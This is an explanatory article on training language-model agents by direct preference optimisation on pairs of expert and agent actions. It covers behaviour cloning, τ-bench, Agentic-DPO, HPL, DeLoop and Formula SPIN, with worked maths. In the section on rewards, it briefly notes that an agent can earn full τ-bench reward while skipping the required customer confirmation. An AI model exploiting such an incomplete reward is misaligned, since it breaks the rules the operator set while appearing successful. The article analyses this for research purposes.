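# Training agents by direct preference optimisation on pairs of expert and agent actions

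## Learning from an expert's actions without a reward

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task over several turns, each time calling a tool or writing to a user and then reading the result. Developers often train such agents by imitation learning, using recordings of an expert (a person or a stronger model) doing the same kind of task. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a training method that raises the probability of one output relative to another. It was first applied to pairs of texts that human raters had compared. The method described here applies DPO to expert recordings. At each point in a recording, the model in training proposes its own next action, and the DPO loss trains it to prefer the expert's action, without anyone scoring either one.

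### State, action and policy

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for agents that deal with customers, simulates a shop with 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders and 15 tools for reading and changing the database. In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If she can't do both, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. The return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, so once she has confirmed, the agent should call `return_delivered_order_items` with the order number, the bottle's item number and her payment method as arguments.

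The state is everything the agent can see when it acts: its instructions, the shop's rules, the list of tools, the conversation so far and the latest message or tool result. The action is whatever the agent writes next, which is a tool call here and a reply to the customer at other turns. Many agents write out some reasoning before the call, and Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, count that reasoning as part of the action. A trajectory is the full run of states and actions from the first message to the last. The policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the model seen as a probability distribution over actions, given a state. It is unrelated to the shop's rules, which people in customer service also call a policy.

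A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole action is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and its log-probability is a sum:

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log \pi(a_j \mid s, a_{<j})$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens in the action and $a_{<j}$ stands for the tokens already written. Suppose the return call had only four tokens (tool name, order number, item number, payment method) with probabilities 0.9, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.8. The product is 0.65 and the log-probability is −0.43. Real calls are longer, and length matters: forty tokens at 0.98 each leave the whole action with a probability of only 0.45. The sum runs over the action's tokens alone. The state is given, so its tokens do not count.

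### Behaviour cloning and what it lacks

The simplest way to use the recordings is behaviour cloning, which raises the probability of expert actions by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Its loss is the average negative log-probability of the expert action $a^E$ over the recorded states:

$$L_{\text{BC}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,\,a^E)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a^E \mid s)\right]$$

The loss is lowest when the policy gives every action the same probability as the expert does. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two such distributions are. The divergence from $p$ to $q$ is the average of $\log\,(p(a)/q(a))$ over actions drawn from $p$. It is zero when the two distributions agree, grows when $q$ gives little probability to actions that are common under $p$, and can change if $p$ and $q$ are swapped. Behaviour cloning minimises it with the expert as $p$ and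 the policy as $q$.

The cloning loss depends only on the probability of the expert's action. In Mei Davis's case, the tempting mistake is to run the exchange, which she did ask for and which uses the same order number and payment method as the return. Once the exchange goes through, the return is no longer possible. Cloning raises the probability of the return call, so the total probability of all other outputs must fall. But the loss is the same whether the lost probability came from the exchange call or from gibberish that no agent would write.

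In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small language model, on the preferred answers from a dataset of human comparisons. The log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers rose together, and the rejected answers sometimes ended up more probable than the preferred ones. This was one small model on chat data, and part of the rise must come from the model learning the dialogue format that both kinds of answer share. Correct and incorrect tool calls probably share even more. A return call with the wrong item number has nearly every token in common with the right one, so training on the right one may well make both more probable.

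Another weakness of cloning is that the recordings cover only the situations the expert got into. If the agent runs the exchange by mistake, it faces an order it can no longer return and a customer who wanted the larger saving, and a careful expert will have left no example of how to recover. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gave the classic statement of the problem. A policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ at the expert's states can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps. Roughly, there are $T$ chances to slip, and each slip can spoil all the remaining steps. With an error rate of 1% and 20 steps, that allows 4 mistakes, compared with 0.2 if each slip affected only its own step. The paper's remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), lets the learner act, asks the expert what to do at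 the states the learner reached, and adds the answers to the training data, so it requires an expert who is available to answer.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that theorists have relied too heavily on the quadratic figure, which is a worst case. They analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which SFT uses. They proved that the shortfall in reward grows only linearly with the number of steps if the expert always acts the same way in the same state and the learner uses one set of parameters at every step. If the total reward also has a fixed ceiling, the shortfall need not grow at all. Their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game supported this. The proof assumes that the learner's model class contains the expert's policy, which is doubtful when a small model copies a much larger one. If the expert acts at random, the shortfall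 can still grow quadratically.

In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how far language-model agents drift from the expert they imitate. They took two agents cloned from a stronger model's trajectories on software repair, ran the agents and the expert on the same ten problems, converted the history at each turn into a vector, and compared the resulting distributions. The distance between agents and expert dipped until about turn 10, rose steeply until turn 30 and then kept rising. The cloned agents did drift away from the expert's states, but the distance doesn't measure how much harm this does, since an agent can take a different route and still fix the bug.

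Training on pairs of expert and agent actions addresses the missing contrast, because the loss now includes the agent's own likely mistake and trains the agent against it. It helps much less with unfamiliar states, because both actions in a pair start from a state in the recordings. Chen and Yuille (2026) describe this in *Agentic-DPO* as the method's main difference from reinforcement learning with live interaction.

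### What a reward would add

In reinforcement learning, the agent makes complete attempts at a task, called rollouts, and each one receives a score, called the reward. Training makes the actions in high-scoring rollouts more likely. In τ-bench, the reward is 1 if the final database matches the single correct outcome and the agent's messages contain the required facts (for Mei Davis, the figures 54.04 and 41.64). Otherwise, the reward is 0.

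The trainer learns from this whether the agent's own way of handling the customer worked, including at states that only the agent would reach, which no recording can show. The agent can in principle end up better than the expert. But the only feedback is a single number at the end of the conversation, and a 0 doesn't show which turn went wrong. The score can also be incomplete. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent that issues the return without asking the customer to confirm may still score 1, although it has broken the shop's rules.

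Developers also have to build the reward. For τ-bench, this meant rewriting each simulated customer's instructions until they allowed only one final database state, and running every retail task more than 40 times to find any remaining ambiguities. Where no program can check the outcome, developers usually train a reward model, a second network that learns from human comparisons to predict which output people would prefer. Rollouts are also slow. Each turn has to wait for the environment's response to the previous one, so the steps of one attempt cannot run in parallel, as Deng, Dou and colleagues (2024) stress in *From Novice to Expert*.

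### What "reward-free" leaves in place

Reward-free training here means training without an environment score, a reward model or human ratings. The only label is which of the two actions came from the expert. Deng and colleagues use the term only for plain behaviour cloning and call their own expert-versus-agent comparison a "step-wise reward", though its DPO version uses no explicit score. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) also describes a reward-free method, in which the agent tries its own actions at the expert's states and learns from what follows, such as error messages and page changes. That method needs a working environment, whereas expert–agent pairs only require the agent to write down its action, not execute it.

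A reward can still be used earlier, to select the expert trajectories. For their question-answering tasks, Deng and colleagues had GPT-4 produce the trajectories and kept only those whose final answer exactly matched the correct one. The preference training that followed used no score.

The method also assumes that the expert's action is better than the agent's. Behaviour cloning doesn't need this assumption. Foster and colleagues allow the expert to be any policy, good or bad, because the aim is only to do about as well as the expert. Nothing in preference training checks whether the agent's action is actually worse. It usually will be for a weak agent. But τ-bench, for example, lets the agent look things up in different ways and still earn full marks, because lookups leave the database unchanged. If the expert checked the order first and the agent would have checked the customer's profile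 first, the loss penalises a good action. It would also penalise an action that avoided one of the expert's mistakes. The assumption becomes less reliable as training succeeds, because a better agent proposes fewer actions that are worse than the expert's.

### From human preferences to single actions

Researchers extended the idea to agents in stages. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* to simplify reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that process, developers fine-tune a model on demonstrations (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), train a reward model on human comparisons, and then run reinforcement learning against the reward model, with a KL penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. DPO replaces the last two stages with one classification loss on the compared pairs. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models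 to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, January 2024) removed the need for human comparisons. Its method, SPIN, has the model answer each prompt in a fine-tuning dataset and treats the dataset's answer as the preferred one. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on a set of benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16, where further SFT on the model's own fine-tuning data had stopped helping or made the model worse. SPIN compared whole responses, but StepAgent, which Deng and colleagues released in November 2024, cut expert trajectories after every action and compared the expert's action with the agent's at that step. One of its two variants used the DPO loss. In July 2026, Chen and Yuille's Agentic-DPO kept the single-step comparison and added several measures to stabilise it. They reported that a 9-billion-parameter model solved 41.4% of τ-bench's retail tasks, against 21.7%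 after SFT alone.

### Who would use it

Learning from an expert's actions suits a team that already has good trajectories but no easy way to score new ones. A retailer may have thousands of conversations that its staff resolved, with every database action on record, but no simulated customers for an agent to practise on. Another team may have stored trajectories from a stronger commercial model. Demonstrations take little extra effort to collect when they are a by-product of work already done. They can be harder to get in other settings. Rafailov and colleagues observe that for ordinary text, people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one.

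Several alternatives need more access to the expert than a recording gives. DAgger queries the expert throughout training. On-policy distillation, in which a teacher model grades the student's own attempts token by token, needs the teacher's token probabilities, which Li and colleagues note are not available from closed commercial models. Reinforcement learning can do without an expert, but it has to generate rollouts, which takes time. On τ-bench, with their 9-billion-parameter model, Chen and Yuille found that a training step of Agentic-DPO took 1.6 times as long as an SFT step. A step of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores groups of rollouts against each other, took 13.6 times as long as an SFT step. They attribute Agentic-DPO's extra time over SFT to processing two actions instead of one. That would not cover the time spent sampling the agent's actions beforehand, so the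 full gap between Agentic-DPO and GRPO may be somewhat smaller.

Chen and Yuille could not run GRPO on Mind2Web, a collection of recorded web-browsing sessions, because the recordings lacked the step-level reward that GRPO needs. Training on pairs of expert and agent actions needed only the recordings. They expect that live interaction may still be worthwhile when the important decisions lie far outside what the expert recorded.

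## Building the pairs of expert and agent actions

A training pair consists of a state from a recording, the action the expert took there, and an action the agent would have taken instead. The recordings already contain the first two, so building a pair requires only getting the agent's action and deciding whether it belongs in the training data.

### From a recording to a pair

StepAgent does this in the simplest way. Deng and colleagues cut each expert trajectory after every action, so that a trajectory with $n$ actions gives $n$ shorter ones, each ending in an action to learn:

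$$(o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_i, a_i), \qquad i = 1, \ldots, n$$

Here $o_i$ is the $i$-th observation and $a_i$ is the expert's action after seeing it. The developer then hides the last action, prompts the agent with everything before it, and samples one action. A recording with 12 actions yields 12 pairs. Since the recording fixes all the states in advance, the developer can sample at all of them in parallel.

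StepAgent's equations keep every sampled action, including one identical to the expert's. A pair of identical actions has no effect on training, because the DPO loss depends on the difference between the two actions, which is always zero. A pair that differs only in spacing or in the order of arguments is worse, because the loss then trains the agent to prefer one way of writing the right decision over another.

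Chen and Yuille filter the samples to prevent this. At each expert state, Agentic-DPO goes through four steps:

1. Sample $K = 4$ actions from a recent copy of the model in training.
2. Parse each one into a decision (a tool and its arguments), and discard any that will not parse.
3. Discard any whose decision matches the expert's after normalising the arguments.
4. Keep the remaining action with the highest log-probability. If none remain, skip the state for now.

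In an example from their appendix, the expert looks up a τ-bench customer by name and zip code. Only the expert's action comes from that appendix; the message and the agent's samples below are illustrative. Suppose a customer has written that his name is Yusuf Rossi, that his zip code is 19122 and that he wants to return something. The agent's four samples might be:

| Sampled action | Log-probability | Outcome |
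|---|---|---|
| The expert's call, with the zip code listed first | −0.5 | Discard: same decision |
| The expert's call, with a closing bracket missing | −6.2 | Discard: will not parse |
| A lookup by an email address that the customer never gave | −2.1 | Keep |
| A reply asking for the order number | −7.4 | Discard: less probable |

The finished pair, with the calls in shorthand, would be:

```
State
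  instructions, shop rules, list of tools, the customer's message

Expert action (preferred)
  find_user_id_by_name_zip(first_name="Yusuf", last_name="Rossi", zip="19122")

Agent action (rejected; invented for this example)
  find_user_id_by_email(email="yusuf.rossi@example.com")
```

Choosing the most probable action that differs from the expert's trains the agent against the mistake it is most likely to make. This choice probably also favours short actions, which tend to have higher log-probabilities.

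The filter also concentrates training on states where the agent is unreliable. If the agent makes the expert's decision with probability 0.9, all four samples will match it about 66% of the time ($0.9^4$), and the state will give no pair. If the probability is 0.5, this happens only 6% of the time.

Chen and Yuille varied $K$ on StableToolBench, a benchmark for tool use, with a 2-billion-parameter model. Raising $K$ from 1 to between 2 and 4 improved accuracy, and larger values added little. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from finding one plausible mistake at each state, and that covering more of the agent's possible actions is unnecessary. More samples also mean fewer skipped states, which may help explain the early gain. At a state where the agent agrees with the expert 90% of the time, one sample has a 10% chance of giving a pair, and four samples have a 34% chance.

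Chen and Yuille's datasets are small, with 3,786 recorded expert actions each for StableToolBench and τ-bench, and 7,362 for Mind2Web. On StableToolBench, Agentic-DPO trained on a quarter of the trajectories matched SFT trained on all of them, even when the SFT data included the rewritten copies described at the end of this section.

### Single steps, groups and whole trajectories

A single action is the smallest unit that a pair can compare. Several other methods compare longer stretches of behaviour and use a reward to decide which is better. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier ones, ETO and IPR, and introduces a third, hierarchical preference learning (HPL).

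In ETO, the agent attempts the whole task. If its final reward is lower than the expert's, the two complete trajectories form a pair. The label reflects whether the task succeeded, which is what the developer cares about. But the loss covers every action in both trajectories, so if one bad step out of 20 ruined the attempt, training also discourages the 19 sound ones.

IPR starts from each state in the expert's trajectory. The agent proposes its own action and continues to the end of the task, and IPR pairs everything the expert did from that state with everything the agent did. Researchers call these pairs step-level even though they cover more than one step. StepAgent and Agentic-DPO compare only the next action. IPR also uses further rollouts to estimate the expected reward after each step.

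HPL adds groups of consecutive actions, such as those needed to fetch an apple from the fridge. Gao and colleagues tried four ways of cutting an expert trajectory into groups. The two simplest were to cut it into three equal parts or after every three actions. The third was to cut it wherever the model was unusually uncertain about its next action, and the fourth was to have GPT-4o divide it into subtasks. For each expert group, the agent then produces a group of the same length from the same starting point.

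To score a group, they execute it, let the agent try to finish the task from there five times, and average the final rewards. In a simplified example with three attempts, the agent has just cleaned an apple that belongs in the fridge. It finishes the task in two of the three attempts, so the group scores 0.67. Training begins with short groups where the expert's score is far above the agent's, and longer groups and smaller score gaps come later. The full loss is the sum of a behaviour cloning loss and three DPO losses, one each for pairs of trajectories, continuations and groups.

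Gao and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to measure the resources needed to generate the data on ALFWorld, a simulated household that agents control with text commands. The last row of the table follows from how StepAgent and Agentic-DPO work.

| Method | What a pair compares | Reward needed | Model calls | Time to generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | Whole trajectories for the same task | Final score of each attempt | About 30,000 | 1 h 7 min |
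| IPR | Everything after a shared state | Final scores of rollouts from each step | About 750,000 | 6 h 13 min |
| HPL (group pairs only) | Groups of actions from a shared state | Final scores of five rollouts per group | 194,000 to 221,000 | 3 h 21 min to 4 h 15 min |
| StepAgent and Agentic-DPO | Single actions at a shared state | None | 1 or 4 per expert action | No comparable figure |

The HPL row understates the total computation, because HPL also trains on trajectory and step pairs. For Agentic-DPO, one pass over 3,786 expert actions takes 15,144 calls, each producing a single action. The saving in time may be larger than we would expect from the number of calls, because single-step pairs need no environment. Gao and colleagues found that generation time depended mainly on how many environments could run in parallel and how long it took to reset them to the right state.

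HPL had the highest average score of the methods compared across ALFWorld, a simulated online shop and a set of database queries. With a 7-billion-parameter model, SFT scored 60.9, ETO 63.5, IPR 63.8 and HPL 67.3. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the scores were 52.0, 55.4, 55.5 and 59.4, in the same order. IPR made about 25 times as many model calls as ETO, but the difference between their scores was smaller than the variation between training runs. The choice of where to cut the groups also made little difference. With the larger model, HPL scored 66.3 when the groups were cut after every three actions and 67.3 when they followed GPT-4o's subtasks.

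When Gao and colleagues removed one DPO loss at a time, performance fell most without the group loss. But HPL's lead doesn't show that training on groups of actions alone would work better than training on single actions, since HPL combines all three kinds of pair and uses more rollouts than ETO. The comparison also didn't include a reward-free method like Agentic-DPO.

Chen and Yuille compared Agentic-DPO with ETO. With their 9-billion-parameter model, ETO averaged only 20.9% on τ-bench, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points over three runs. They attribute this to the high variance of learning from full trajectories. But the standard deviation was only about 2 points with the 2- and 4-billion-parameter models, so one bad run may account for much of the 9-billion-parameter result.

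Gao and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for groups. Comparing only $k$ actions leaves out the rewards that come afterwards. They show that this distorts the loss by at most

$$\frac{2\beta R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^{k}$$

where $\beta$ is the main setting of DPO, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount applied to rewards for each step of delay. The distortion shrinks as groups get longer. The variance, meanwhile, is at most about $k/T$ of the variance from comparing whole trajectories of $T$ steps, which favours short groups. The argument is of limited use for their own benchmarks, which give a single reward at the end and so call for a $\gamma$ close to 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and groups of three actions, the bound is $194\,\beta R_{\max}$, far too loose to guide the choice of length.

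### Pairs from the agent's own repetitions

Researchers can also build pairs without an expert or a reward if some feature of the agent's behaviour is plainly undesirable. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) does this with repeated actions. It defines a loop as a tool call that repeats an earlier one with the same arguments and gets exactly the same result. The repeated call is the rejected action, and the preferred action is the first later one in the same attempt that is neither a loop nor the same call.

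In one task, the agent has to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searches for an unvisited server, gets the position (3, 0), and later repeats the search twice with the same result because it never marked that server as visited. Eventually it calls `MarkVisited(row=3, col=0)`. DeLoop pairs this call with the repeated search and trains the agent to prefer the call.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on CodeGym, which turns coding problems into tasks with many tool calls. The agent had to summarise its history whenever the history exceeded 4,096 tokens, which made loops more common. After an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on 8,000 pairs, the share of tasks with a loop fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, and the average number of steps fell from 15.00 to 4.67. Task success hardly changed, rising from 25.1% to 25.9%. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained on pairs from its own attempts,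 task success rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

The rejected actions were essential. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model on only the preferred actions, 37.7% of tasks still had a loop and success fell to 21.3%. The choice of preferred action mattered less for stopping loops. Replacing the first suitable action with a random later one gave a loop rate of 3.7%, though it slightly lowered success, to 23.3%. These results support the idea behind expert–agent pairs, that showing an agent its own mistakes teaches it more than imitation alone. This benefit is easier to show for loops, where the mistake is obvious, than for an arbitrary disagreement with an expert.

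DeLoop's pairs have a weakness that expert recordings don't. The preferred action came later in the attempt, when the agent had seen more, but the pair attaches it to the earlier history. This is harmless in the server example, because the agent already knew the position. But in another pair, the preferred action is `Done(answer=1)`, which submits a final answer, and training an agent to submit it earlier may teach it to guess.

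Chen and colleagues asked the 8-billion-parameter model for its next action at 250 points where it had previously looped. The untrained model ended the task 3.6% of the time and the trained model 24.0%, but the trained model was no more likely than the untrained one to take the recorded preferred action. Some of the reduction in steps therefore probably comes from finishing early. But the trained model also looped less while working, since loops fell from 24.9% of all steps to 2.5%.

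### When the agent's action is as good as the expert's

Agentic-DPO's filter removes an agent action only if its tool and arguments match the expert's. A different action that would work equally well, such as a harmless lookup, passes the filter and becomes a rejected action. Many replies to the customer probably do too, because Agentic-DPO treats a reply as a call to a tool named `respond`, and two polite requests for the same confirmation can be worded quite differently. Unless the normalisation goes further than Chen and Yuille describe, the filter would count them as different decisions.

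Choosing the most probable of the remaining actions may make this worse. If the model is reasonably competent, that action is more likely to be sound than one the model would rarely choose.

Researchers can measure how common this fault is in spreadsheet formulas, because a program can run two formulas and compare the results. *Formula SPIN* (Xie, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write a formula from a table and a question in plain English. The method builds on SPIN and uses the dataset's formula as the reference that the model should prefer. In each iteration, 15–20% of the model's formulas differed from the reference but gave the same result, as `A1+A2+A3+A4+A5` does when the reference is `SUM(A1:A5)`.

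The share is much higher among the formulas that could form a pair, since the model learns nothing from a formula identical to the reference. After removing some low-quality outputs, Xie found that at the start of self-play, 71.4% of the model's formulas matched the reference exactly and 83.9% gave the correct result. So about 44% of the 28.6% that differed were correct. By the last iteration, the figures were 76.1% and 88.3%, and about 51% of the differing formulas, which the model was learning to avoid, were correct.

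Some of the rejected formulas were arguably better. To build a comparison method, Xie had GPT-4.1 choose between the model's formula and the reference formula whenever both gave the same result, based on criteria such as brevity and readability. GPT-4.1 chose the model's formula in 28.8% of all the resulting pairs. Xie also inspected 500 of the reference formulas by hand and judged that 18.3% could be shorter or more idiomatic.

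Wrong rejections can also contradict each other. In one example, the reference is `SUM(A1:A5)` and the model writes `A1+A2+A3+A4+A5`, so the loss lowers the probability of the long addition. In another, the long addition is the reference and the loss lowers the probability of `SUM`. With unmodified SPIN, the share of test formulas that exactly matched the reference peaked at 71.9% after iteration 1, then fell to 71.1% and 70.6%.

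Xie's remedy is to run both formulas and weight the pair by the result. A wrong formula gets a weight of 1. A formula that is identical to the reference or fails to run gets 0. A correct formula written differently gets

$$w = 0.25 \times \frac{n_{\text{correct}}}{n_{\text{correct}} + n_{\text{wrong}}}$$

where $n_{\text{correct}}$ and $n_{\text{wrong}}$ count the differently written formulas that gave the right and the wrong result. If there are equally many of each, the weight is 0.125. With this change, exact matches kept rising, from 72.5% after iteration 1 to 74.1% and then 74.9%. The final model gave the correct result on 87.1% of test questions, compared with 82.4% for unmodified SPIN and 81.1% for SFT. Part of this gain may come from discarding formulas that failed to run, which unmodified SPIN keeps.

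Xie also tried giving correct alternatives no weight. Exact matches dropped to 70.1%, but the model still gave the correct result 86.9% of the time. So penalising correct alternatives taught the model to write in the dataset's style but barely improved correctness. A developer who cares only whether an agent completes its tasks would lose little by leaving such pairs out, if they could recognise them.

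For most agents, it is harder to recognise when the agent's action is as good as the expert's. Running the agent's action requires a working environment, which single-step pairs were meant to make unnecessary. Even then, two actions can have different immediate results and still lead to the same outcome. Methods that use a reward, such as ETO, can check that the agent's attempt did worse before rejecting it.

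Xie's percentages may not carry over to tool calls. Two formulas can give the same result on one table by coincidence and different results on another, which would inflate the count of true equivalents. Xie also argues that the problem is rare in database queries, because different queries seldom return the same rows. Chen and Yuille do not report how many of Agentic-DPO's rejected actions were acceptable. The risk is probably greatest for lookups and replies, where there are many good ways to proceed, and smallest for calls that change the database.

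### When a pair also differs in format

A pair should teach the agent which decision to make, but an expert action and an agent action may differ both in the decision and in how they express it. The loss is computed only from the text and does not separate these differences, so the agent may partly learn to prefer a style.

Chen and Yuille describe this by splitting the log-probability of an action into parts. Let $u$ be the decision, $s$ the state and $\phi$ the format in which both appear as text. Then

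$$\log \pi(u \text{ written in } \phi \mid s \text{ written in } \phi) = G(u \mid s) + H(\phi \mid s, u) + \epsilon$$

where $G$ scores the decision, $H$ scores the way of writing it, and $\epsilon$ is a remainder that depends on neither. Subtracting the agent action's log-probability from the expert action's leaves a difference in $G$, which is what the training should increase, and a difference in $H$, which is a distraction. With only one format, the loss can improve by changing either.

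Their remedy, policy-preserving augmentation, rewrites the same pair in several formats. It first turns both actions into decisions and then writes both out with the same template, which removes differences in spacing or argument order. Each time a pair comes up in training, the program picks one of four templates at random. For the lookup of Yusuf Rossi, these are:

- the call with its usual tool name
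- the same call inside a pair of tags that mark tool calls
- a call to `lookup_customer_by_name_zip`, with the tool renamed in the state as well
- the renamed call inside the tags

If the four formats are balanced, the differences in $H$ should roughly cancel out over many updates, while the difference in $G$ stays the same. Four templates are not enough to guarantee this balance, so it remains an assumption.

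A second kind of rewriting changes the history. The program inserts a wrong tool call and an error message before an expert action, and adds a sentence in which the agent notes the failure and tries something else. The expert's action is still the right one. This gives the agent some practice in states the expert never reached, but only after mistakes that had no consequences. It would not prepare the agent to handle Mei Davis's order after an exchange it cannot undo.

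Chen and Yuille tested the augmentation by removing parts of it. They measured accuracy on the original StableToolBench tasks, which they call canonical, and on versions altered in ways that did not change the right decision, such as renaming tools, shuffling arguments or adding unnecessary tools. The table gives their results for a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, with the gap for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 in the last column.

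| Training | Canonical accuracy (%) | Altered tasks (%) | Gap (points) | Gap for Gemma (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Agentic-DPO | 90.9 | 85.5 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| Without rewritten actions | 88.5 | 75.3 | 13.2 | 14.6 |
| Without rewritten histories | 89.2 | 78.5 | 10.7 | 10.8 |
| Without either | 88.0 | 76.6 | 11.4 | 10.4 |

The augmentation made little difference to canonical accuracy but roughly halved the gap for the Qwen model. It is hard to tell which kind of rewriting matters more, because removing both left a smaller gap than removing only the rewritten actions, and scores on the altered tasks varied by 2 to 3 points between training runs.

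Chen and Yuille also applied the augmentation to SFT without any pairs. The 2-billion-parameter model then scored 83.4% on the canonical tasks and 81.1% on the altered ones, a gap of 2.3 points. Adding the pairs raised both scores but widened the gap to 5.4 points, so some preference for format may remain even with the augmentation. Plain SFT scored 57.1% on the canonical tasks. Either the pairs or the augmentation would have closed most of the distance to 90.9%, and when combined with the pairs, the augmentation mainly adds robustness.

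Two of the nine kinds of alteration resembled the rewriting used in training. The full method scored 89.6% on those two and 86.9% on the other seven, so it generalised beyond the formats used in training. The comparison with augmented SFT is less certain, because Chen and Yuille report about 61% for that baseline in their breakdown by type of alteration but 81.1% in their main results.

Templates can standardise tool calls but not free text. If the expert is a stronger model and its action includes written reasoning, the expert and agent actions in a pair may differ in vocabulary and length throughout, even when they end in similar calls. Replies to customers have the same problem.

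## The loss and what it makes the agent imitate

Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss by assuming that a hidden reward explains human raters' choices. A developer can compute the same loss on pairs of expert and agent actions, but that derivation doesn't explain what the agent then learns.

### From a reward to a loss

Suppose for now that every action $a$ in state $s$ had a known reward $r(s,a)$. Reinforcement learning from human feedback looks for the policy with the highest value of

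$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[r(s,a)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\right)$$

The first term favours actions with a high reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and beta sets its size. Because the KL divergence is itself an average of log-ratios, the two terms combine into one:

$$J(\pi) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}}{\pi(a\mid s)}\right]$$

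The numerator is almost a probability distribution, except that it doesn't sum to 1. Dividing it by its sum over all actions, $Z(s)$, gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi_r(a\mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes $\beta\log Z(s) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is never negative, so the best policy is $\pi_r$.

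In Mei Davis's case, suppose the reference model gives the return call a probability of 0.2, the exchange call 0.6 and everything else 0.2. If the return call has a reward of 1, all other actions have a reward of 0 and beta is 1, then $Z$ is 1.34. The best policy gives the return call a probability of 0.40 and the exchange call 0.45. A larger reward or a smaller beta would shift more probability to the return call.

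This formula is of little direct use for a language model, because $Z(s)$ is a sum over every text the model could write. But it can be solved for the reward:

$$r(s,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} + \beta\log Z(s)$$

The next ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice. It makes the probability that a rater prefers $a_1$ to $a_2$ depend only on the difference between their rewards:

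$$P(a_1 \succ a_2 \mid s) = \sigma\left(r(s,a_1) - r(s,a_2)\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Both actions start from the same state, so both rewards contain the same term $\beta\log Z(s)$, which disappears in the subtraction. What remains contains only probabilities that the developer can compute. Putting the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi_r$ and maximising the probability of the recorded preferences gives the DPO loss. For an expert action $a^E$ and an agent action $a^A$, it is

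$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma(\beta h)\right], \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^E\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^E\mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^A\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^A\mid s)}$$

Here $h$ is the margin. The quantity $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the implicit reward, so called because the policy defines it without a separate reward model.

Dropping $Z(s)$ loses no generality. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards that differ only by a function of the state produce the same preferences and the same best policy, and that, under mild assumptions, each such family of rewards has a log-ratio that represents it. Implicit rewards are therefore comparable only within a state. A higher value for an action at turn 3 than for another at turn 8 doesn't mean that the agent chose better at turn 3.

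### One update in numbers

Before the first update, the policy is usually a copy of the reference model. The margin is then zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. Suppose training raises the return call (the expert action) from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowers the exchange call (the agent action) from 0.6 to 0.3. The margin is

$$h = \log\frac{0.4}{0.2} - \log\frac{0.3}{0.6} = 0.693 + 0.693 = 1.386$$

With beta at 0.1, the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.1386) = 0.626$. It has fallen by only a tenth, although the return call was a third as likely as the exchange call and is now the more likely of the two.

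The loss depends only on the margin, so it would also be 0.626 if the probability of the return call had fallen to 0.1 and that of the exchange call to 0.075. This would be an example of what researchers call likelihood displacement.

The gradient shows how each pair changes the model:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(-\beta h)\left(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^E\mid s) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^A\mid s)\right)\right]$$

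Gradient descent pushes the probability of the expert action up and that of the agent action down. The strength of the push depends on the factor $\sigma(-\beta h)$, which is the probability of the wrong ordering of the pair under the implicit reward. It starts at 0.5, rises towards 1 if the policy comes to favour the agent action more than the reference model did, and falls towards 0 as the margin grows. In the example it has dropped only to 0.465, because a small $\beta$ makes it change slowly with the margin.

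The factor therefore gives more weight to the pairs that the policy still gets wrong. When Rafailov and colleagues left it out, every pair kept the same weight throughout training, and the language model could degenerate.

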